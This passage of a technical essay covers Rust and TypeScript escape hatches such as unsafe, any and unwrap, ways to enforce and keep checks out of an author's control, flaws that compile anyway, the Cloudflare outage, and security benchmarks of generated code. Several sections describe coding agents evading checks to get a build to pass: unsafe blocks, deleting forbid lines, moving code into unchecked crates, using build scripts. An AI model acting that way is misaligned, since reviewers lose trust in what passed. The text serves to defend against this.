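Features that switch a check off offer an easy way to get rid of an error message. For example, the `scores` program that Rust rejected with error E0502 compiles after this change to its second line:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = unsafe { &*(&scores[0] as *const i32) };
scores.push(40);
println!("{first}");
```

The second line converts the reference to a raw pointer and back, so the borrow checker no longer tracks it. The error message disappears, but the program now has the same use-after-free as the C++ version.

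In TypeScript, the most common place for an escape hatch is where data enters the program:

```typescript
const account = (await response.json()) as Account;
console.log(account.balance + 10);
```

The type assertion `as Account` makes the compiler treat the server's reply as an `Account`, whose balance is a number, but it doesn't check the reply when the program runs. If the server sends the balance as the text "12.50" and the program adds 10, JavaScript joins the two values and the program prints "12.5010" without raising an error.

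| Escape hatch | What the compiler stops checking | What happens if the author is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `unsafe` in Rust | Whether raw pointers are valid and calls to unsafe functions are correct | Undefined behaviour, possibly far from the block |
| `any` in TypeScript | Every operation on the value | A run-time error or a wrong result |
| `as Account` in TypeScript | Whether the value really has this type | A run-time error or a wrong result |
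| `// @ts-ignore` in TypeScript | The next line | Depends on the error it hides |
| `unwrap()` in Rust | Whether the program handles a missing value or an error | A panic |
| `let _ = save(&order);` in Rust | Whether the program looks at the result | The order may be lost without a message |

The last two do not weaken memory safety, but they undo the benefit of `Option` and of Rust's similar type for errors, `Result`. The compiler normally warns if a program ignores a `Result`, but writing `let _ =` in front silences the warning.

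Agents have a clear incentive to use these features if their instructions or training reward only a successful build. *AdaTrans*, for example, describes models that respond to borrowing errors with unsafe blocks. Bun's many uses of `unsafe` are harder to interpret, because any author would need unsafe code for its calls to C and C++ libraries.

Comparing agents' and people's code by simply counting escape hatches would be misleading. A project moving from JavaScript to TypeScript starts out full of `any`, and a hardware driver can't avoid `unsafe`. A fair comparison would give both groups the same tasks and count not only the escape hatches but also how many were unnecessary.

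People also leave unnecessary unsafe code in their programs. *deepSURF* (Androutsopoulos and Bianchi, 2025) cites an estimate that one in four Rust projects use unsafe code, sometimes because the safe version is slower or because it is hard to write code that the compiler can verify. When Momeu and Sen asked an agent to look for avoidable unsafe code in git2, it removed 85 uses of the `unsafe` keyword for $13.48, and the crate still compiled and passed its tests. A team could therefore use a second agent to remove unnecessary unsafe code that the first one added, though passing the tests does not prove that a replacement behaves identically.

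### Forbidding the escape hatches

The simplest countermeasure is the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a crate. Within that crate, no later setting can override it. The weaker `deny` lets a programmer make exceptions for individual functions.

The rule doesn't extend to other crates, so the ssh2 program still compiles under it. It also doesn't restrict what a program can do through the operating system. On Linux, a program can open `/proc/self/mem`, a file that represents the program's own memory, and overwrite any part of it with ordinary file functions. Rust classes these functions as safe, and its documentation treats this use of them as outside the language's guarantee. Nobody does this by accident, but an agent trying to change a value it can't otherwise reach might find it.

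An agent that can edit the whole project has easier options, and the build passes with each of them. It can delete the line, move the unsafe code into a new crate that lacks the line and call it from the old one, or add a dependency that contains the unsafe code.

TypeScript's `strict` setting prevents variables from silently getting the type `any` when the programmer declares no type, and it makes the checker track missing values, but it still allows anyone to write `any` or a type assertion. Teams that want to forbid these need a linter, a separate program that searches code for undesirable patterns. A common linter rule bans `any`, but an author can get around it by writing `as unknown as Account` or adding a comment that disables the rule for one line. It is more effective to check data from outside the program at run time and create an `Account` only if every field has the right type.

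Rust's standard linter, Clippy, has rules against `unwrap` and against discarding a `Result` with `let _ =`. Another rule requires a comment on each unsafe block arguing that it is safe. Reviewers can check the argument, but Clippy can only check that the comment exists, and the faulty Binder code had one. A comment is even weaker evidence of safety in generated code than in code written by people, because a model can write a convincing one for any block in seconds, while a person may notice a problem when trying to justify the code.

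### Running the code under Miri or a sanitizer

Some tools look for undefined behaviour while a program runs. Miri executes Rust code step by step and checks Rust's rules about references and valid values, but it can't run C code. Sanitizers add checks to the compiled program. AddressSanitizer detects invalid memory accesses and ThreadSanitizer detects data races in both Rust and C, but they don't check Rust-specific rules.

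In the audits by Momeu and Sen, AddressSanitizer confirmed 119 of the 225 bugs, ThreadSanitizer 22 and Miri 14. Another 13 needed BorrowSanitizer, a newer tool that checks Rust's reference rules across the boundary with C. For the remaining 57, the evidence was usually a crash or wrong output. A project that tests its wrapper only with Miri would therefore miss most bugs of this kind.

All these tools also miss bugs in code that doesn't run. In *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, McCormack and colleagues (2024) ran the existing tests of Rust libraries under an extended version of Miri and found bugs in 37 libraries, including one that the Rust project maintains. But a library's tests normally call its functions as the author intended. The ssh2 bug appears only if a test requests the login methods twice and then uses the first result.

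Fuzzing tries more combinations, with mixed success. Androutsopoulos and Bianchi had a language model write programs that call a library's functions in unusual sequences, then ran them with a fuzzer. In 27 crates with known bugs, their tool found 20 of those bugs and six new ones. Whether a bug appeared, and how quickly, could depend on which function the test program called first. One crate had a function that freed memory twice when it inserted a row into a table. The bug appeared within seconds if the program created the table with one function, could take more than five hours with a second, and never appeared with a third, which creates an empty table.

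If an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can decide which paths the tests run. An agent that never thought of calling a function twice won't write a test that does, so it can leave paths untested without intending to deceive anyone. Trail of Bits' *Rust-proof your code with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (2026) recommends several tools that reduce this problem. Coverage measurement shows which lines the tests never reach. Mutation testing makes small changes to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and reports any change that doesn't make a test fail.

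### Reviewing only the marked places

Reviewers of Rust code often concentrate on the unsafe blocks, since a memory error normally has to involve one of them. But the mistake itself can be in safe code:

```rust
pub struct Buffer { start: *const u8, len: usize }

impl Buffer {
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<u8> {
        if i < self.len {
            Some(unsafe { *self.start.add(i) })
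        } else {
            None
        }
    }

    pub fn grow(&mut self) {
        self.len += 1;
    }
}
```

`get` checks that the position is within the buffer, then reads one byte in an unsafe block. This is correct as long as `len` is the buffer's real length. `grow` increases `len` without reserving more memory, so `get` can then read past the end. If an agent adds `grow` in a later change, a reviewer who searches that change for `unsafe` will find nothing.

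The reviewer therefore has to read all the code that can change what an unsafe block relies on. In Rust, this is usually the module that contains the block, because other modules can't access `len` unless the author makes it public. Small modules make this manageable. For a wrapper, the reviewer also needs the C library's source or documentation, because nobody can spot the ssh2 mistake without knowing when the library frees its buffer.

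### Keeping the settings away from the author

A team can make these measures harder to evade by not letting the author of the code control the checks. The agent may change the program, but the final check runs on a server with settings from the last approved version. A person must approve any new dependency, new escape hatch or change to the settings. Google's build rules against injection work similarly, and only its experts manage the exceptions.

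The team has to treat more files as settings than it might expect. A Rust project can contain a build script, a program that Cargo, Rust's build tool, runs before compiling the crate. The script can read and change files on the machine, so it could alter the checks on a server that doesn't isolate the build. Rust macros can also run code during compilation. The build therefore has to run in an isolated environment, and the server should start the tests and linters separately.

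The approvals also take time, so the number of requests has to stay small. An agent that asks for 50 exceptions a day will either wait for a reviewer or get approvals from someone who has stopped reading the requests. Safe alternatives help with the most common reasons for exceptions. One example is a function that checks a server's reply before turning it into an `Account`. The agent can then satisfy the rule with less effort than requesting an exception.

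## Which flaws remain in code that compiles?

Most vulnerabilities now reported in Rust libraries are not memory errors. The RustSec database listed 138 vulnerabilities between 9 and 30 November 2026, and only eight of their titles describe a buffer overflow or another out-of-bounds access. In Veracode's latest tests of AI-generated code, models introduced a known weakness in 38% of the tasks across four memory-safe languages.

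A type checker can accept a flawed program for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Why the compiler accepts the flaw | Examples | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the rule | Missing authorization, wrong business logic | A specification, tests, review |
| The type is too coarse | Injection, weak encryption | A narrower type |
| The type system doesn't cover the property | Deadlocks, memory leaks, exhausted memory, timing leaks | Limits at run time, load tests, special tools |
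| The language allows the failure | Panics, numbers that wrap around | Compiler settings, linter rules, proper error handling |

### Rules that nobody stated

This function lets a customer of a web shop download an invoice:

```rust
fn download(user: &User, number: u64, db: &Database) -> Option<Invoice> {
    println!("{} asked for invoice {number}", user.name);
    db.find_invoice(number)
}
```

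The code returns the invoice with the requested number, whoever owns it. A customer looking at invoice 1041 can change the number in the web address to 1042 and read somebody else's. All the types are correct, but the code lacks authorization, a check that this user may see this invoice. One more line would add it: `.filter(|invoice| invoice.owner == user.id)`.

A team can stop users from seeing each other's invoices by giving `find_invoice` a second argument, the user, and having it search only that user's invoices. If an agent adds a new page that calls the function without a user, the code won't compile. But someone has to think of this rule before the compiler can enforce it, and the same is true of business rules, such as whether a customer may combine two discounts.

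RustSec lists many real cases of flaws that, like the `x + 2` mistake, got past the type checker. In the library `bsv-rs`, a signature-verification function returned `true` for every token and every key. The SSH library `russh` signed with keys that require the user's confirmation without requesting it. Because of a reversed comparison, the DNS library Hickory could accept one record as proof that almost any domain name does not exist.

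### Types that are too coarse

Here is a line that records failed logins:

```rust
println!("Login failed for {name}");
```

In a log injection attack, a visitor might enter a name that contains a line break followed by "Login succeeded for admin", which adds a genuine-looking line to the log. This works because the type of `name` allows any text, including line breaks. A wrapper type like Google's `TrustedSqlString` could exclude names with line breaks.

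Cryptography has the same problem with numbers and bytes:

```rust
let stored = md5::compute(password);
```

Code that protects passwords with MD5, an old hash function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, can still compile. Computers calculate MD5 so fast that an attacker who steals the fingerprints can try billions of passwords a second. Argon2, a function designed for passwords, is deliberately slow. Both functions produce bytes, so if a program stores the result as plain bytes, the compiler accepts either one.

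An advisory for `sequoia-openpgp`, a Rust library for encrypted messages, is an extreme example. The library accepted RSA public keys with an exponent of 1. RSA encrypts a message *m*, written as a number smaller than *n*, by calculating

*c* = *m*^*e* mod *n*

where *e* and *n* make up the public key. If *e* is 1, then *c* = *m*, so the "encrypted" message is the message itself. The exponent is a whole number, and so is 1.

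### Deadlocks, exhausted memory and timing

Rust prevents data races, but its rules don't cover the order in which threads take locks:

```rust
fn transfer(from: &Mutex<u64>, to: &Mutex<u64>, pence: u64) {
    let mut from = from.lock().unwrap();
    let mut to = to.lock().unwrap();
    *from -= pence;
    *to += pence;
}
```

Suppose two threads call this function at the same moment:

1. One thread transfers money from account A to account B and locks A.
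2. The other transfers money from B to A and locks B.
3. Each now waits for the lock that the other has, and neither will ever release it.

This is a deadlock. It happens only if both threads take their first lock before either takes its second, so a test can run the function thousands of times without triggering it. The usual remedy is a convention, such as always locking the account with the lower number first, and the compiler doesn't check that either.

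Memory leaks are also possible in safe Rust. The ownership rules make sure that a program never frees memory too early, but a program may keep it forever, for example by adding every visitor's session to a table and never removing one. An attacker may not even need a leak to exhaust the memory:

```rust
let count = u32::from_be_bytes(header) as usize;
let answers: Vec<Answer> = Vec::with_capacity(count);
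```

A program reads from a message how many answers will follow and reserves memory for them. If a four-byte header gives a count of 4.29 billion and each answer takes 24 bytes, the program tries to reserve about 103 gigabytes. `russh` had a flaw of this kind that anyone could trigger without logging in.

A program that compiles can also take too long to finish. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) describes a Python function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to calculate Fibonacci numbers. The function checked that its input was a non-negative whole number but set no upper limit. When a security test used 10¹⁵ as the input, the function ran until the test software stopped it after 60 seconds. The model that graded the test still passed it. Even Dafny, which normally requires a proof that every loop ends, would accept a loop like this because it would end after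 a finite number of steps.

A timing leak reveals a secret through the time a calculation takes:

```rust
for i in 0..16 {
    if guess[i] != secret[i] { return false; }
}
true
```

If a loop compares a guess with a 16-byte secret and stops at the first wrong byte, a guess whose first byte is right takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves to the next byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, each repeated to average out noise, instead of up to 256¹⁶. The function's type doesn't specify how long it runs, so type checking doesn't catch the leak. Cryptographic libraries avoid it with comparisons that always examine every byte.

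### Numbers that wrap around

Some failures are in the language on purpose, because excluding them would make programs slower or harder to write. Integer overflow is one:

```rust
fn total(price: u32, quantity: u32) -> u32 {
    price * quantity
}
```

A customer orders 100,000 machines at £500 (50,000 pence) each. The total of 5 billion pence is too large for a `u32`, so a release build wraps it around by subtracting 2³², and the program bills the customer £7,050,327.04 instead of £50 million. A team can switch on the overflow check for release builds as well, or write `price.checked_mul(quantity)`, which returns `None` if the result doesn't fit.

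Panics, including those from `unwrap`, are the other main case. How much harm a panic does depends on what else stops with the program.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

A panic of this kind took down a good part of the web for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025), whose network delivers and protects other companies' websites, published a detailed account the same day.

Cloudflare's software scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. The model that calculates the score needs a file that lists its features, the characteristics of a request that it considers. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines.

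At 11:05 UTC, the company changed the permissions in that database. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. Until then, it had returned columns from only one place. After the change, it also returned columns from the underlying copies, so many features were listed more than once.

The bot software reserved memory for at most 200 features. About 60 were in use, so the limit seemed generous, but the new file exceeded it. The code that loaded the file checked the limit and returned an error, and the next step was a call to `unwrap`. In simplified form, with invented names:

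```rust
let features = load_features(&file).unwrap();
```

The thread panicked with the message "called Result::unwrap() on an Err value", and visitors to customers' websites got an error page. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* says the check was probably in the function `append_with_names`.

Finding the cause took hours, partly because the failures were intermittent. Cloudflare was updating its database machines one by one, so the query sometimes ran on a machine that hadn't been updated yet and produced a good file, and the network recovered for a while. The company's status page, which is hosted by another company, also failed, by coincidence. The team at first suspected an attack. By 14:30 it had replaced the file with an earlier one, and by 17:06 everything worked again. Cloudflare called it the worst outage since 2019.

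Rust's memory safety held throughout, and the type system had even pointed to the danger. `load_features` returned a `Result`, so the programmer had to decide what to do about an error, and decided to stop. A linter rule against `unwrap` would have drawn attention to this line. It would not have been enough, though, if the programmer had then passed the error on to code that also answered every request with an error page. What would probably have helped is to keep the last good list:

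```rust
match load_features(&file) {
    Ok(new) => features = new,
    Err(error) => report(error),   // keep the old features
}
```

No type requires this. Somebody has to decide that slightly outdated bot scores are better than no website.

A program that keeps running after an error can also cause problems. Some customers were still on Cloudflare's older proxy, which received the same file. It kept answering requests but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots turned away real people while the proxy appeared to work normally. For customers who didn't use the scores, this was much better than an error page.

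Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, to add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere at once, and to review how each part of the proxy behaves when something fails.

### An audit of Rust projects with AI agents

Attackers can look for inputs that cause such panics, and agents make the search easy. Sergei G (2026) described such a search in *rust-in-peace*, a report to oss-security, a mailing list about security problems in open-source software. The author built the agents for defensive work and ran them on popular Rust libraries and a few larger programs.

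By 6 August, he had 63 confirmed findings and had sent 71 reports to maintainers. Thirty-three of the problems had been fixed or otherwise settled. Two of the bugs were in Chromium's Rust image code, three in text layout software, and six in OpenAI's Codex.

The post names the kinds of flaw but not how many there were of each:

- **Panics and other ways to stop a service.** A damaged file or message makes the program give up.
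- **Calculations that explode.** A program that compares every entry in a list with every other needs about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 entries, but 500 billion for a million.
- **Shortened numbers that reach unsafe code.** The expression `length as u16` turns 65,537 into 1. If the program reserves one byte and an unsafe block then copies 65,537, the result is a buffer overflow.
- **Unsound functions**, like the one in `ssh2`.
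- **Ordinary logic errors**, including the usual mistakes of web applications.

The list probably overrepresents panics, because Gordeychik's agents had to demonstrate each flaw and a crash is easy to demonstrate. To show that a customer can read the wrong invoice, an agent must first know who is supposed to read it.

Sergei G also found that many flaws were two or three layers below the application. For example, a browser may use an image library that uses a decompression library, and a bug in the decompression library can be reachable from a web page. Fixing the bug doesn't protect the browser's users until the image library adopts the fixed version and the browser adopts the updated image library.

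### What share each kind makes up

The share of memory errors depends on which software one counts. It was about 70% in Microsoft's products and below 20% in Android by 2025. For Rust libraries, the titles of the 138 RustSec entries from November give a rough answer:

| What the title describes | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow or other out-of-bounds access | 8 | 6% |
| Panic, abort or stack overflow | 25 | 18% |
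| Excessive use of memory, time or network requests | 27 | 20% |
| Everything else, mostly missing or wrong checks | 78 | 57% |

Six of the eight memory errors are in `openssl`, a wrapper for a C library. The last row includes invalid signatures that a library accepted, file writes outside the permitted folder, and one timing leak in RSA decryption.

Sorting by title is imprecise, and three weeks is a short period. A quarter of the entries concern Hickory, which somebody evidently searched very thoroughly, and some of its bugs appear twice because two of its packages contain the same code. RustSec lists unsound functions separately unless they count as vulnerabilities. It listed 15 of these in the same weeks, and counting them all as memory errors would raise that category's share to 15%.

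The table covers libraries, which rarely contain code that controls who can see data such as an invoice. In finished web applications, missing authorization and injection probably make up a larger share of the flaws, and panics a smaller one.

### Veracode's tests of generated code

Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for weaknesses, has published the best-known tests of generated code since 2025. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), each task gives a model a program with a gap that the model can fill securely or insecurely. The prompts contain no advice about security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result.

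In the latest round, from October 2026, 18 models completed tasks in Python, C#, JavaScript and Java. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that 38% of the results had a weakness, down from 44% in the summer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did best but still failed 27% of the tasks.

Veracode tested for SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography, so the 38% doesn't cover memory errors, missing authorization, deadlocks or panics. In all four tested categories, the usual type doesn't distinguish safe values from dangerous ones. The figure also depends heavily on which flaws are tested. In the 2025 round, models failed 45% of all tasks, but Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* gives failure rates of 86% for cross-site scripting and 88% for log injection.

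The improvement since the summer was mainly in avoiding cross-site scripting, which Veracode considers the easiest of these flaws to avoid by recognising a pattern. Models made little progress on log injection, where avoiding the flaw requires following a value through several functions.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) reports that about 100% of generated code had correct syntax, but only 56% passed the security check. A compiler could hardly have caught the flaws behind those failures. Static typing did not visibly help either. For the summer round, eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that 63% of Python code passed but only 30% of Java code did, although Java has the stricter compiler. Java's older libraries or older examples in the training data may explain its lower pass rate.

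The scanner may also be responsible. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) notes that such tools raise false alarms, miss real flaws, and work better for some languages than for others. Veracode's use of its own scanner also makes its sales argument circular. Co-founder Chris Wysopal says that a mid-priced model plus Veracode scanning is more accurate than the best model without any checks, but this study counted a flaw only if the scanner reported it, so the scanner finds every flaw by definition.

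### BaxBench attacks the programs

*BaxBench* (2025) avoids this problem by attacking the generated programs. In each of its 392 tasks, a model has to write the server side of a web application. The tasks combine 28 applications with 14 frameworks (collections of ready-made code for web servers) in six languages. One framework, Actix, is for Rust, and none is for C or C++.

The benchmark first tests whether the program works, then runs real exploits against it. For example, a path traversal exploit can place random text in a file that visitors should not be able to read, then request a name such as `../../secret.txt`. If the reply contains the text, the program is definitely insecure. The exploits reach the program through web requests, so the same ones can test programs in every language.

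In early 2025, the best model got 62% of the programs to work, and exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs, according to *BaxBench*. Von Arx and colleagues later tested newer models on the same applications and on 40 new ones, for which AI had written the tests and exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest scores:

| Applications | Programs that work | Work and resist the exploits | Working programs that an exploit breaks |
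|---|---|---|---|
| 28 original ones | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| 40 new ones | 83% | 36% | 57% |
| The 10 hardest of the new ones | 83% | 25% | 70% |

The number of working programs hardly changes, while the number of secure ones falls by more than half. Harder applications have more entry points to attack, but the new exploits are also stricter. When von Arx and colleagues ran AI-written exploits against programs for the original 28 applications, those exploits marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the original exploits had. A manual check of 71 of the AI-written exploits found only one that was wrong. A *BaxBench* security score is therefore an upper limit, because the benchmark tests programs only against attacks that somebody thought of.

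Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and the only newer results here come from Farinha, who had Claude Opus 4.7 write the original 28 applications in two Python frameworks. Exploits succeeded against 13 of the 47 working programs (28%). That is no clear improvement on Sonnet 4.5, though the two set-ups differ.

The evidence on Rust is older. The models of early 2025 did worse in less popular frameworks, including Actix, both at writing working programs and at making them secure. These scores are a poor guide to current models, but Rust had no obvious advantage in this benchmark anyway. Its compiler accepts a path such as `../../secret.txt` as readily as Python does, and the other languages tested are also memory-safe.

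### Models that were never told the rule

Farinha argues that a model can score low on such tests either because it couldn't write the secure version or because it wasn't told that this kind of security was required. The published *BaxBench* results for Claude Opus 4.5 partly support him. With the standard prompt, 56.1% of its programs worked and resisted the exploits. When the prompt named the weaknesses that the exploits would test, the share rose to 68.6%.

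No developer has such a list in advance, so Farinha tried a more realistic one. An agent selected suitable requirements from a general security manual, without any information about the exploits, and added them to the prompt. Opus 4.5 then wrote the 28 applications in one Python framework:

| Prompt | Programs that work | Work and resist the exploits | Share of working programs that resist |
|---|---|---|---|
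| Standard | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| With requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| With the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The requirements made the working programs more secure but reduced their number. Some programs failed because of reasonable security checks. One would not start because the benchmark had given it a secret of only 11 characters, and another required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`. Other failures were mistakes, such as a check that rejected every valid input.

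With 28 applications, none of these differences is statistically reliable, and Farinha wrote the manual himself. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern when it had a model work out the likely risks of a task before writing the code. On *BaxBench*, this helped most in Go.

Written requirements also have gaps. In one of Farinha's applications, an attacker could send a regular expression (a search pattern) that takes the server extremely long to process. None of the manual's 41 requirements for this application covered this problem. The exploit succeeded when the prompt included those requirements, as it had with the standard prompt, and failed only when the prompt named that weakness.
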